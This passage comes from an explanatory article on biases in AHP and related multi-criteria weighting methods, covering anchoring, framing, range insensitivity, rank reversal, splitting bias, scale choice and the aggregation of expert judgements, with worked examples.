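- Having the shops 100 metres away instead of 500 was also worth as much as cutting the commute from 15 km to 10 km.

Either the two answers about rent or the two about shops are enough to calculate weights for all three criteria. This participant's rent answers gave weights of 0.600 for rent, 0.250 for commute and 0.150 for shops, while the shop answers gave 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143. The averages for all 336 participants differed in the same direction.

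| Criterion | Comparisons with the most important criterion | Comparisons with the least important criterion | All comparisons combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 | 0.581 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 | 0.299 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 | 0.116 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to anchoring. In their account, participants start from the worst level of the criterion they are adjusting and stop too soon, so they accept too small an improvement in it, which makes that criterion look more valuable than it is. This is plausible, but the gap is a form of inconsistency that would also appear if people were reluctant to give very large ratios. The participant above valued rent at 2.4 times the commute and the commute at 2 times the shops, which implies that rent is worth 4.8 times the shops, but answered 4 when asked directly.

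To see whether such differences matter, Sun and colleagues simulated 100 sets of five flats and ranked the flats in each set with each participant's weights. On average, the two types of comparison gave rankings that disagreed on the order of about 1.5 of the ten pairs of flats. Since the average weights differ by only 0.02 to 0.06, much of this disagreement probably comes from participants being inconsistent in different directions.

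The two flat-hunting studies share a questionnaire and the same 440 recruits, so they are not independent. More importantly, none of these experiments tested AHP.

### Where an anchor could enter an AHP session

AHP differs from these methods in a way that may help. It has no fixed starting number such as 10 or 100, and the expert compares every criterion with every other, so no single criterion serves as the reference throughout. But a session offers several other openings:

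- The first comparison may set a standard. An expert who calls the first pair a 5 may judge later pairs by whether they seem stronger or weaker than that one.
- The instructions may include a worked example with a particular answer.
- An online form may have a slider that starts at a particular value, often 1 for "equal".
- A senior colleague may give an opinion before the others answer.

Such an anchor could change which option wins. Suppose the hospice group from the earlier sections would have answered 3, 3 and 5 on paper, but a slider starting at 1 pulls each answer halfway back, to 2, 2 and 3. The size of this pull is invented. The weights change from 0.637, 0.258 and 0.105 to 0.540, 0.297 and 0.163, and option Y beats option X by 0.505 to 0.495, whereas X would have won on paper. The group could not detect the pull from the CR, which improves from 0.033 to 0.008.

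The AHP experiments described below varied the order of the comparisons and the wording of the criteria, but not the example answers, the slider's starting position or what a colleague said beforehand. Concern about those three comes from general research on anchoring, which seems strong enough to justify easy precautions but doesn't provide an estimate of how far AHP weights would move.

### The order of the comparisons

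Order can matter within a pair as well as between pairs. An expert might judge "safety compared with cost" a little differently from "cost compared with safety", perhaps favouring whichever criterion comes first. *Incorporating within-pair order effects in the analytic hierarchy process* (1993) models this as a separate effect that multiplies the ratio of the weights. The analyst tests whether the effect is statistically significant. If it is, the analyst removes it when estimating the weights, which would otherwise reflect the criteria's position as well as their importance.

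Standard AHP makes such an effect hard to notice, because the analyst asks about each pair once and fills in the reciprocal. The effect may also add up across pairs if the questionnaire follows the rows of the matrix, because the first criterion is then named first in all its pairs and the last criterion is named second in all of its own. Suppose, for illustration, that being named first raises an answer by 20%, and that the hospice group gave its answers of 3, 3 and 5 with A always named before B and B before C. With every pair reversed, the same people would have answered about 2.1, 2.1 and 3.5. The weights would be 0.560, 0.290 and 0.150, and Y would narrowly beat X. The 1993 paper provides a method and numerical examples, but these do not show how large the effect usually is.

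Researchers at the Institute for Information Recording in Kyiv have studied the order in which experts compare pairs. They propose that the expert first rank the criteria roughly, then compare the pairs furthest apart in the ranking and work towards neighbouring ones. *Reduction of the Number of Expert Pair-wise Comparisons During Decision Support* (2020) draws on 1950s experiments in which people judged physical properties such as length, heaviness and loudness. According to Kadenko, Andriichuk and Homeniuk, those experiments found larger errors for objects near the middle of the ranking.

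*Significance of the Order of Pairwise Comparisons in AHP* (2022) describes a test in which each expert built a model with five to seven criteria and compared the criteria three times, with the widest pairs first, in random order, and with the widest pairs last. When the experts saw all three sets of weights, in most cases they found the set from the widest-first order most adequate. That order also produced slightly lower CRs.

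This is encouraging but weak evidence. The paper states that the experiment produced too little data to be statistically credible, and CR was often above 0.10. The outcome measure was also the experts' own opinion of the weights, and such opinions looked close to random in Ishizaka and Antoniades's travel task. The larger Budapest experiment by Bozóki and colleagues found no effect of order on CR, though it tested different orders.

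In a later simulation study, *Stability of Ranking-Dependent Pair-Wise Comparison Patterns in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, the Kyiv group (Tsyganok, Kadenko and Andriichuk, 2026) generated comparisons from known weights, added errors of up to 30% and measured how far the recalculated weights could differ from the originals. They tested three ways of asking only some of the questions. One starts with the pairs that are furthest apart, another compares every item with the best and worst, and the third compares every item with the best and second-best. With seven items, each method needs 11 comparisons, while full AHP needs 21.

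When errors were equally large for all pairs, starting with the pairs furthest apart in the ranking was the least stable of the three orders. Its gap to the best-and-worst pattern narrowed when errors were somewhat smaller for distant pairs. In an earlier version of the simulation, Kadenko and colleagues made errors shrink in proportion to the distance in the ranking, and this order came out slightly ahead. Its advantage thus depends on an assumption about how people make errors, which a simulation without people can't test.

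### The wording of the criteria

The clearest experiment on AHP itself concerns framing, which means describing the same facts in different terms. Patients are more willing to have an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. People generally feel losses more strongly than equal gains, about 2.25 times as strongly in one well-known estimate, so a criterion may seem more important when it is described as a loss.

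Melnik-Leroy and Dzemyda (2021), in *How to Influence the Results of MCDM?*, tested this in Lithuania during the COVID-19 pandemic. They recruited people mostly from Facebook groups about the virus and asked them to help choose a policy against a second wave. The participants compared six criteria in pairs, which took 15 comparisons. Four criteria had the same wording for everyone. The other two were about doctors and hospital beds, and their wording depended on the group:

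| Criterion | Loss wording | Gain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Proportion infected with COVID-19 | Proportion who avoided infection |
| Hospital beds | Proportion already occupied by COVID-19 patients | Proportion still available for COVID-19 patients |

Melnik-Leroy and Dzemyda excluded participants whose answers were too inconsistent or who failed the attention checks, leaving 198 people in the analysis, 102 with the loss wording and 96 with the gain wording. Combining each group's comparisons into one table gave the following weights.

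| Criterion | Weight with loss wording | Weight with gain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital beds | 0.300 | 0.197 |
| Doctors | 0.223 | 0.193 |
| Local outbreaks | 0.163 | 0.203 |
| Availability of tests | 0.160 | 0.185 |
| Imported cases | 0.107 | 0.162 |
| Disinfectant and protective equipment | 0.048 | 0.059 |

The loss wording raised the weight of hospital beds by about 50% and made them the most important criterion, whereas local outbreaks ranked first with the gain wording. The weight of doctors changed much less, so wording does not affect every criterion equally. As a control, the experiment included pairs in which both criteria were worded the same way for the two groups. The groups did not differ significantly on those pairs, which makes it unlikely that different opinions about the pandemic explain the effect.

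The wording also changed which policy ranked first. Melnik-Leroy and Dzemyda had set the scores of three policies in advance and ranked them with TOPSIS, a method that favours options close to an imaginary best option and far from an imaginary worst one. The third policy ranked first with the loss weights, and the second ranked first with the gain weights. A different set of policies might have had the same winner both times, so the experiment shows that wording can change a decision, but not how often it does.

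Both combined tables would easily have passed the consistency check, with CRs of 0.008 and 0.002.

One possible objection is that the two wordings do not mean exactly the same thing. Other patients also use beds, so the share occupied by COVID-19 patients and the share still free need not add up to 100%. This might explain some of the larger effect for beds, but it gives no obvious reason why the occupied share should matter so much more.

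If a change of wording can move a preference weight from 0.197 to 0.300, neither figure reliably measures what people value, and the analyst might do better to report the range. For predictive weights, comparing the estimates with outcomes could at least show which wording led to better ones.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The best-known remedy in this field is to use two opposite anchors. In the best-worst method (BWM), the expert picks the most and least important criteria, then compares the most important one with all the others, and all the others with the least important one, on a scale from 1 to 9. The method then finds the weights that make the largest mismatch with these answers as small as possible. The hope is that errors from the two anchors will cancel out.

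In the Tehran experiment, 84 students named the same most and least important criteria in all three methods. Their average weights were as follows.

| Criterion | Swing weighting | SMART | BWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.367 | 0.425 | 0.555 |
| Second | 0.292 | 0.304 | 0.240 |
| Third | 0.222 | 0.207 | 0.144 |
| Least important | 0.119 | 0.065 | 0.061 |

Rezaei and colleagues conclude that BWM is less prone to anchoring. They reason that SMART and swing weighting make weights too equal, so a method that spreads them more widely should be closer to the truth. But nobody knows the students' true weights, and a method can also spread weights too widely. If the students answered BWM in whole numbers, as is usual, the mildest preference they could express between two criteria was 2 to 1, while in swing weighting they could give 100 and 80. This difference in scales alone could raise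 the top weight in BWM.

Rezaei and colleagues' proof that SMART spreads weights more widely than swing weighting raises a further difficulty, because it assumes that SMART scores fall short of the true scores by the largest proportion for the least important criteria. If so, SMART already gives the top criterion too much weight, and BWM, which gives it even more, would be further from the true weight. Rezaei's estimation experiment supports the view that SMART weights are too equal, but it used only one task, with graphs, and did not include BWM.

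Sun and colleagues' study of trade-offs is weak evidence that the best-worst method (BWM) reduces errors. Using both the most and the least important criterion gave weights between those from using either one alone, but the study calculated the combined weights from the same answers, so they were almost bound to fall in the middle. With three criteria, the combined method always gives the least important one exactly the same weight as the comparisons with that criterion alone. A more convincing test would use questions with known answers and measure whether BWM's errors are smaller.

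Jafar Rezaei, who invented BWM, wrote or co-wrote all four of these studies of anchoring in other methods. Tests by people with no stake in BWM would therefore be useful, though his involvement is no reason to dismiss the studies, and the experiments with suggested rents do not depend on BWM. Analysts who already use AHP have less to gain from switching to BWM than the argument suggests, because the full set of AHP comparisons includes every pair that BWM uses.

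Removing the anchor is simpler and better supported by evidence. In the 2025 experiment, Sun and colleagues had a third group name a midpoint without any suggestion, while two more groups considered both a low and a high value, in opposite orders. For rent, the average midpoint was 43% of the range with no suggestion and 45% or 46% with both values, depending on the order, compared with 42% for low values only and 49% for high values only. The three remedies did not differ significantly. The results for commuting distance were less clear, as the groups that considered both values averaged 39% and 40%, no higher than the low group. Since opposite anchors take more effort and did no better, it makes sense to leave out the suggestion where possible. In AHP this would mean using a blank answer field instead of a preset slider, and practice examples from an unrelated subject with a mix of strong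 and weak answers.

Randomising the order of comparisons for each expert prevents the same first comparison from influencing the whole panel in the same way. The first comparison can still influence each expert, but averaging across the panel can reduce the effect. Randomising helps much less when there is only one expert. For order within pairs, the analyst can put each criterion first in about half of its comparisons, or give half the panel a questionnaire with each pair reversed and see whether the weights differ.

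Ranking the criteria first probably helps experts notice a reversed answer. It doesn't seem to remove anchoring, because SMART starts with a ranking and its scores still stay close to the anchor of 10. A ranking only sets the order of the criteria, while anchoring affects how much more important experts judge one criterion to be than another.

Collecting answers before any discussion keeps a senior colleague's stated opinion from anchoring the rest of the panel, and it takes almost no extra effort. Rezaei and colleagues list group decision-making among the remedies for anchoring, reasoning that different people start from different anchors. This works only if the anchors do differ. If everyone hears the head of department say "safety is at least a 7" before answering, averaging their answers will not remove the bias.

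None of these steps deals with framing, because wording the questions as losses affects every expert, whatever the question order. Sun (2026), in *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, examined several remedies for framing in a related method, including describing all the criteria in the same terms and asking for trade-offs as both gains and losses. For AHP, an analyst could give each wording to half the panel, as Melnik-Leroy and Dzemyda did, and check whether the winning option changes.

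### Does expertise protect against anchoring?

Most participants in these experiments were not experts on the decision. In the two studies of SMART and swing weighting they were students, in the flat-hunting studies they were members of an online panel, and in the framing experiment they were mainly members of the public. The Tehran students knew about multi-criteria methods, but their weights still depended on the method used, so familiarity with the technique evidently does not remove this effect.

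Knowledge of the subject may help more. Rezaei and colleagues cite five studies in which people who knew more about a problem were less affected by anchors, but they warn that findings on remedies for anchoring conflict and may not apply in other settings. Other research shows that anchors also affect professionals. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment in which a dice roll influenced the sentences that legal professionals proposed, and evidence that economic forecasters stay too close to recent figures. They also cite a meta-analysis of legal decisions in which expertise and the anchor's relevance could change the size of the effect.

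None of this research involved experts filling in AHP comparisons, so any conclusion about them is partly a guess. Expertise seems likely to help most with predictive weights, because experts can compare a number on the form with what they have observed. A geologist may have mapped hundreds of landslides, but a hospital board member deciding how much weight to give patients relative to the institution has no comparable evidence, even after years on the board.

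## Do the hierarchy, the scale and the word "importance" change the weights?

In AHP, experts judge which of two criteria is more important, but the usual question leaves open what "important" refers to. The analyst also decides how to group the criteria and which number stands for each verbal label. These choices can change the weights even when the experts' views stay the same.

### Importance depends on the amounts at stake

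Suppose a town council is comparing two ways to make a road junction safer. Traffic lights cost €1 million and would prevent five injuries a year. A roundabout costs €2 million and would prevent ten. The council thinks that saving the extra €1 million is worth 1.5 times as much as preventing the extra five injuries, so cost gets a weight of 0.6 and safety 0.4. The lights cost half as much and prevent half as many injuries, so AHP gives them scores of 0.667 on cost and 0.333 on safety. The roundabout's scores are the reverse. The lights therefore have the higher weighted total, 0.533 against 0.467.

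At another junction, plain signs cost €10,000 and would again prevent five injuries a year, while flashing signs cost €20,000 and would again prevent ten. The scores are the same as before, because one option still costs half as much as the other. If the council also keeps its weights, it chooses the plain signs, which save €10,000 but prevent five fewer injuries a year.

That contradicts the council's own judgement. If €1 million is worth 1.5 times as much as preventing five injuries, and every euro is worth the same, then €10,000 is worth 0.015 times as much as preventing those injuries. The weights should be 0.015 for cost and 0.985 for safety, and the flashing signs should win by 0.662 to 0.338. The council can't say whether cost is more important than safety until it knows how much money and how many injuries are at stake.

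Predictive weights depend on the range too. Steepness may matter a lot for landslides in general, but if every slope in a valley is between 30 and 32 degrees, steepness can't explain much about which of them fail.

### How far people adjust their weights

Range insensitivity is the failure to change a criterion's weight when the gap between its best and worst levels changes. Researchers measure it with an index that is 1 if people adjust their weights as much as the theory requires and 0 if they don't adjust them at all. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collected the results of earlier experiments. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found values between 0.17 and 0.75, averaging 0.34.

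How the question is asked makes a large difference. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), Fischer compared three ways of asking it, with the following results.

| Method | Range sensitivity index |
|---|---|
| Rating importance directly | 0.12 |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 |
| Trade-offs between imaginary options | 0.63 to 0.78 |

The two methods that mention the range did much better, though neither reached 1. (Trade-off questions have their own weakness, since Sun and colleagues found that the answers depend on which criterion serves as the reference.)

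Beattie and Baron ran six experiments in 1991, and in five of them the range had no effect on the weights. The exception used arbitrary scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, which the participants could not relate to anything they knew. Plausibly, people judge a familiar criterion such as cost by their own idea of a normal range and pay little attention to the range they are given.

AHP weights seem to respond too little to the range of the options. In *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, Lin (2013) tested a bottom-up version of AHP, in which people compare the options before the criteria and so should already know how much the options differ. The AHP weights were still significantly less sensitive to the range than swing or trade-off weights, and Lin concluded that working from the bottom up might not solve the problem. Experts apparently need the question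 to mention the range, even when they have already seen it.

The same problem occurs in practice. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) mentions two examples, both from studies that did not use AHP. In a wind-farm study, one stakeholder gave seven times as much weight to a rise in public acceptance from 4.5 to 5.5 on a ten-point scale as to a difference of €117 million in investment costs. In the other study, a low weight on economic criteria put the most expensive option first, which surprised two stakeholders.

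An example from Monat shows how large the adjustment may need to be. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 when choosing between three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the cheapest car scores 10 on price and the most expensive scores 0, the cheapest wins by 7.0 points to 3.0, although the most expensive is better on fuel economy, performance and style. A full adjustment for the narrow price range would cut the weight of price to 0.18, and the most expensive car would win easily. But with an index of 0.62, about what Fischer found for swing weighting, the weight would fall only to 0.51, and the cheapest car would still win by 5.07 to 4.94. Monat made the example vulnerable by giving a heavy weight to a criterion on which the options hardly differ.

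### Stating the range

The simplest remedy is to put the range into the question. The council's analyst could ask, "Which is worth more, cutting the cost from €2 million to €1 million or preventing ten injuries a year instead of five, and how many times more?" This is a swing question in the form of an AHP comparison. For the weights to match the answers, the analyst must also score the options so that the worst level in the question gets 0 and the best gets 1. If the options change, the analyst must either keep using the old levels for scoring or ask the experts again.

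Montibeller (2018), in *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives*, describes how analysts did this for the United Nations' food and health agencies. An international group ranked seven categories of dry food, such as cereals and nuts, by the need to control contamination. One criterion was the burden of disease, measured in years of healthy life lost in outbreaks since 1990. This ran from 18 for seeds, which scored 0, to 136 for dried protein products, which scored 100. The group used swing weighting, so it could judge the difference between 18 and 136 years against, for instance, the difference in export value.

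Monat prefers to keep the ordinary question about importance and fix the ends of the scale instead. The buyer names a terrible price and an excellent one, say $20,000 and $12,000, which score 0 and 10 regardless of what the available cars cost. A $200 price difference then hardly affects the score. In a test with 42 students and staff, this method ranked the best all-round car first for everyone, while swing weighting did so for 41. Most participants also found Monat's method easier.

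The test is limited because Monat had decided in advance which car ought to win. The prices that participants considered terrible also ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, so the same weight for price meant different things to different people. A panel using this method would first need to agree on both ends of the scale.

Even a clearly stated range helps only if people understand its consequences. Marttunen and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment on pollution control in which participants gave too much weight to the level of emissions compared with the illness that emissions cause. When a criterion is an indirect measure, as emissions are here, it is better to estimate the outcome, such as illness, and ask about that.

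### Dyer's criticism and the replies

In *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Dyer (1990) argued that the rankings AHP produces are arbitrary. He objected to the assumption, called hierarchic composition, that the analyst can set the criteria weights independently of the levels below them. He said that virtually all published uses of AHP to rank options relied on it. The junction example shows the problem, because the council set its weights for one pair of options and applied them to another. Dyer proposed combining AHP with multiattribute utility theory, which ties each weight to a range of outcomes.

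*An Exposition of the AHP* (Saaty, 1990) and *Reply to "Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process" by J. S. Dyer* (Harker and Vargas, 1990) responded in the same issue of *Management Science*. *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker, 2009) later summarised the AHP side's answers to its critics. It distinguishes AHP weights, which represent importance, from utility theory weights, which are scaling constants that convert one criterion's units into another's. It argues that a long-standing criterion can acquire an importance of its own, apart from any particular set of options.

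This is a fair description of how people talk. A hospital board may believe that patients matter more than the institution, whatever the proposals before it. But AHP multiplies the weight by a score, so the weight works as an exchange rate whether or not anyone intended it to. With a weight of 0.6 for cost, the council gives up preventing five injuries to save €1 million at one junction, and gives up preventing the same number to save €10,000 at the other. Dyer seems right that the second decision doesn't follow from anything the council believes.

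### Why a copy can change the ranking

Rank reversal has the same source. Belton and Gear pointed out in 1983 that adding a copy of an existing option can change the order of the others. Suppose geologists score two hillsides, P and Q, for landslide danger on rainfall and steepness, with equal weights. Q is four times as dangerous as P for rainfall, and P is three times as dangerous as Q for steepness. They then add a third hillside, R, identical to Q.

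| Hillsides compared | Hillside | Rainfall score | Steepness score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | P | 0.200 | 0.750 | 0.475 |
| | Q | 0.800 | 0.250 | 0.525 |
| P, Q and R | P | 0.111 | 0.600 | 0.356 |
| | Q | 0.444 | 0.200 | 0.322 |
| | R | 0.444 | 0.200 | 0.322 |

Adding R moves P above Q in the danger ranking, although neither hillside has changed. The scores under each criterion must sum to 1, so adding R lowers the scores of P and Q, and it lowers their rainfall scores more because R has a lot of rain. Each point of rainfall score now represents more rain than before, but the weight on rainfall is still 0.5.

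*Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) proposes avoiding such reversals by linking the weights to the way the analyst rescales the scores. In this example, the total for rainfall danger has grown from 5 units to 9 and the total for steepness from 4 to 5. Raising the two weights in the same proportions and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.590 for rainfall and 0.410 for steepness. Q then scores higher than P again, 0.344 to 0.311.

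Saaty and colleagues reply that some reversals are legitimate. In their example, a woman slightly prefers one of two hats, but buys the other one when the shop assistant finds an identical copy of her favourite, because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat. For cases where uniqueness doesn't matter, they recommend AHP's "ideal mode", which gives the best option under each criterion a score of 1 and measures the others against it, so that adding copies doesn't change the ranking.

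The hat example is reasonable for a preference, but it has no equivalent for predictive weights, because a hillside doesn't become safer when a similar one appears on the list. The ideal mode doesn't solve the council's problem either. At both junctions, the cheaper option would get 1 for cost and the more expensive one 0.5, and the plain signs would still win. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* (1995) takes the middle position that rank reversal doesn't by itself invalidate AHP but makes it necessary to identify the situations that suit the method. AHP would suit a ranking of hillsides by danger only if the scores had fixed units.

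### Splitting a criterion

The council could treat "environment" as one criterion, or it could list air, water, wildlife and noise. A criterion tends to gain total weight when the analyst divides it into sub-criteria, which is called splitting bias. Marttunen and colleagues review five experiments on this bias, and all five found it. The bias can persist even when researchers tell participants to avoid it.

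Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, explain the effect as a form of anchoring. In their model, people start with equal weights for all the items in a group, then adjust them towards what they really think, but not far enough. A simple version for a person who goes exactly halfway is

stated weight = ½ × (1/n) + ½ × intended weight,

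where n is the number of items in the group. Suppose two such people weight cost and the four environmental criteria, which they consider equally important to each other. They can weight all five in a single list, where each item starts at 0.20, or first weight cost against the environment as a whole, where each starts at 0.50.

| Person | Intended weight of cost | Stated weight in a single list | Stated weight against the environment as a whole |
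|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The list understates how important cost is to the first person, and the hierarchy overstates how important it is to the second. An analyst who used the list with the first person and the hierarchy with the second could get a cost weight of 0.35 from both and conclude that they agreed.

An analyst can detect the problem by using both formats with the same person. Here the two answers differ by 0.15, half the distance between the starting points of 0.20 and 0.50. The analyst can infer that the person moved halfway from each starting point to the intended weight, and work back to that weight. Jacobi and Hobbs collected both kinds of answer from employees of an electric utility, who weighted environmental and economic criteria for expanding the power system. The answers fitted the model, so Jacobi and Hobbs used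 it to estimate corrected weights. Such a correction is only as accurate as its assumption about how people adjust, and there is no outside value against which to test corrected preference weights.

### Lopsided hierarchies in real studies

Most research on these effects has used students and imaginary decisions. Marttunen and colleagues looked for the same patterns in 61 real environmental and energy studies, 20 of which used AHP. In almost all the studies that described their procedure, people weighted the criteria through a hierarchy. Only five of the hierarchies had the same number of criteria in every branch.

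To see whether this mattered, they took 23 of the uneven hierarchies, with 103 sets of weights, and compared the largest branch with the smallest. In 71% of the sets, the average criterion in the smallest branch had more weight than the average criterion in the largest. In about a third, the two branches had roughly the same total weight despite their different sizes. They also looked for the highest-weighted criterion in 65 of these sets. It was outside the highest-weighted branch in 20 sets, and in 17 of those it was in the smallest branch.

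Marttunen and colleagues call this pattern asymmetry bias. They give the example of seven equally important sub-criteria, two in one branch and five in another. Each should get 1/7 of the weight, so the larger branch needs 2.5 times as much as the smaller one. If people give the branches 0.5 each, each sub-criterion gets 0.25 in the smaller branch and 0.10 in the larger one.

Still, the pattern doesn't prove that the weights in these studies were wrong. Someone who cares about the environment as a whole may want it to have the same total weight whether the analyst divides it into two parts or five. In that case, each of the five parts should get less weight than each of the two. We can't tell from the published weights whether people thought this way.

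The highest weight is also lower in longer lists, averaging 0.40 in hierarchies with up to five criteria and 0.18 in those with more than 15. In three studies, the five to eight least important criteria together counted for as much as the most important one. The participants may have intended this, but an analyst should ask them or check whether the result holds without the minor criteria.

The standard advice for avoiding splitting bias, given in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015), is to weight through a hierarchy, but that is the procedure that produced the asymmetry. Some analysts hide the sub-criteria until people have weighted the main criteria, so that a detailed branch doesn't look more important, but people may then misunderstand what a heading such as "environment" covers. It seems safer to build two reasonable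 hierarchies, or a hierarchy and a single list, and check whether the same option wins with both. If it doesn't, the experts need to discuss how much weight each main heading should get.

### Are the weights too equal?

Equalising bias is the tendency to give criteria weights that are too similar. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, tested five weighting methods on 146 university students choosing a form of public transport. These were probably the same students as in their anchoring study, which had the same number of participants and the same task. AHP and the best-worst method showed less of the bias than SMART, swing weighting and point allocation (dividing a fixed number of points among the criteria). Arranging the criteria in a hierarchy reduced the bias in all five methods.

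Marttunen and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence of the bias in real studies. In 96 sets of weights for the main criteria, the lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and only 5% of the sets were close to equal. They also checked studies whose main criteria were economic, social and environmental, where equal weights might seem natural. The lowest weight was more than three quarters of the highest in only 5 of those 55 sets.

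These findings don't really conflict, because Marttunen and colleagues were looking for nearly equal weights, and weights can differ widely but still by less than they should. In the experiment on distances from Portsmouth described earlier, participants using AHP gave the nearest city nine times the weight of the furthest, when the correct ratio was 21.

As with the best-worst method in the anchoring study, AHP's wider spread of weights is not necessarily more accurate, and some of it may come from the answers AHP allows. An expert who ranks four criteria but wants to separate them only slightly can score them 100, 90, 80 and 70 in swing weighting, which gives weights of 0.294, 0.265, 0.235 and 0.206. In AHP with whole numbers, the smallest preference the expert can state is 2, and using it for every pair gives weights of 0.391, 0.276, 0.195 and 0.138.

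Montibeller and von Winterfeldt suggest ranking the criteria before judging ratios, and using a hierarchy to weight them. Using a hierarchy fits the result with the students, but it brings back the problem of uneven branches. Analysts can also tell experts what their weights imply, for instance that the top criterion counts only three times as much as the bottom one, and ask whether they agree.

### What the scale from 1 to 9 allows

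Saaty's scale limits how large any weight can be if the answers are consistent. A criterion gets the highest possible weight when the expert rates it 9 against each of the others and rates the others as equal. With n criteria, that weight is 9/(n + 8), which is 0.75 for four criteria and 0.50 for ten. A geologist who thinks that rainfall accounts for 90% of the danger cannot express this view in a model with four criteria. To allow ratios above 9, Saaty groups items of similar size and links the groups.

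The steps are also uneven. With two criteria, moving from 1 to 2 raises the favoured one's weight from 0.50 to 0.67, while moving from 8 to 9 raises it only from 0.89 to 0.90. Salo and Hämäläinen proposed a "balanced" scale in 1997, on which each step adds 0.05.

Other researchers have attached different numbers to the same nine steps. *Contribution of the ratio scale of expert judgments*, by Sáenz-Royo and Chiclana, lists seven scales from the literature. The table applies each scale to the hospice group's answers, which were "moderate" for A over B, "moderate" for B over C and "strong" for A over C. The last column shows which of the two options from the first section would win.

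| Scale | Moderate | Strong | Extreme | Weights of A, B and C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saaty's | 3 | 5 | 9 | 0.637, 0.258, 0.105 | X |
| Power | 9 | 25 | 81 | 0.839, 0.138, 0.023 | X |
| Geometric (Lootsma) | 4 | 16 | 256 | 0.762, 0.190, 0.048 | X |
| Logarithmic | 2 | 2.585 | 3.322 | 0.523, 0.302, 0.175 | Y |
| Root | 1.732 | 2.236 | 3 | 0.490, 0.312, 0.199 | Y |
| Balanced | 1.5 | 2.333 | 9 | 0.478, 0.315, 0.207 | Y |
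| Geometric (Finan and Hurley) | 1.25 | 1.563 | 2.441 | 0.410, 0.328, 0.262 | Y |

The group chose the same words each time, but the weight of benefits to the patient ranges from 0.41 to 0.84 across the seven scales, and Y ranks first on four of them.

Sáenz-Royo and Chiclana compared the scales by modelling experts who make mistakes. The modelled experts are more likely to identify the better of two options if the options differ widely in value or the expert is more skilled. Sáenz-Royo and Chiclana judged each scale by the expected quality of the options chosen. When the experts knew the numbers behind the scale, the balanced scale did best and the power scale worst. When the experts had only the verbal labels, the difference between those two scales was below 8%, which Sáenz-Royo and Chiclana take as a sign that AHP is stable.

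This is compatible with the table. The choice between X and Y can flip easily because their totals are close, but choosing the worse of two nearly equal options loses little value. The average loss can therefore be small even if the scale often changes the winner. The result also comes from modelled experts, so it doesn't show how strong a preference real people have in mind when they say "moderate".

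Saaty and colleagues argue for the 1 to 9 scale because it has a theoretical basis and did well against other scales on many examples with known answers. These tests are relevant to predictive weights, though "moderately more important" might mean 1.5 times to a geologist and 4 times to a hospital board. For preference weights, only the person answering can say which number is right.

The analyst can therefore print the numbers beside the labels and ask whether the expert means "three times as important", or ask for the ratio directly. If only the verbal answers are available, the analyst can recalculate the weights with the balanced scale in a few minutes and check whether the same option still ranks first.

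## How many experts are enough, and how should their answers be combined?

Many AHP studies ask several experts and average their answers. Averaging reduces the errors that differ between experts, but not the errors they share. Published advice on panel size ranges from one person to more than 400, largely because the advisers have different aims.

### Averaging the comparisons or the weights

Analysts usually combine experts' answers in one of two ways. In the aggregation of individual judgements (AIJ), they average the answers for each pair into one group table and calculate the weights from it. In the aggregation of individual priorities (AIP), they calculate each expert's weights first and then average them.

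Averaging experts' pairwise comparisons requires the geometric mean. Suppose one expert rates A five times as important as B, and another rates B five times as important as A. Their answers for A against B are 5 and 1/5, which have an ordinary average of 2.6. Their answers for B against A are 1/5 and 5, which also average 2.6, so each criterion would be 2.6 times as important as the other. The geometric mean is √(5 × 1/5) = 1 in both directions, which makes A and B equally important.

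Aczél and Saaty proved in 1983 that the geometric mean is the only rule for combining experts' answers that meets some modest requirements. *How Many Judges Should There Be in a Group* (Saaty and Özdemir, 2014) explains that each expert's answer must enter the calculation separately and in the same way, a unanimous answer must stay as it is, and doubling every answer must double the result. The combined answer for B against A must also be the reciprocal of the combined answer for A against B.

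In the example, the average is "equal", which neither expert believes. Two experts who both answered "equal" would produce the same average, so the average alone doesn't show whether the experts agreed. For preference weights, the compromise may suit nobody. For predictive weights, it makes more sense to ask why the answers differ by a factor of 25 than to average them. Either way, the analyst should publish the individual answers or their spread.

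For the criteria weights alone, the choice between the two routes often doesn't matter, and using geometric means throughout gives exactly the same weights either way. The choice matters more when the experts also score the options, because AHP then adds up scores across criteria. *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Forman and Peniwati, 1996) gives an example with three people, two options and three equally important criteria. The table shows how many times better each person finds option 1 than option 2, assuming the extreme answer on the second criterion is 99, as on the first.

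| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Total for option 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/9 | 0.256 |
| Person 2 | 1/2 | 99 | 1/9 | 0.474 |
| Person 3 | 99 | 1/2 | 1/9 | 0.474 |
| Geometric mean | 2.91 | 2.91 | 1/9 | 0.530 |

All three people prefer option 2, but the combined table puts option 1 first. This can't happen if the analyst averages the three people's totals instead. However, the example depends on answers far beyond Saaty's scale. With 9 in place of 99, the combined table would also favour option 2, by 0.589 to 0.411.

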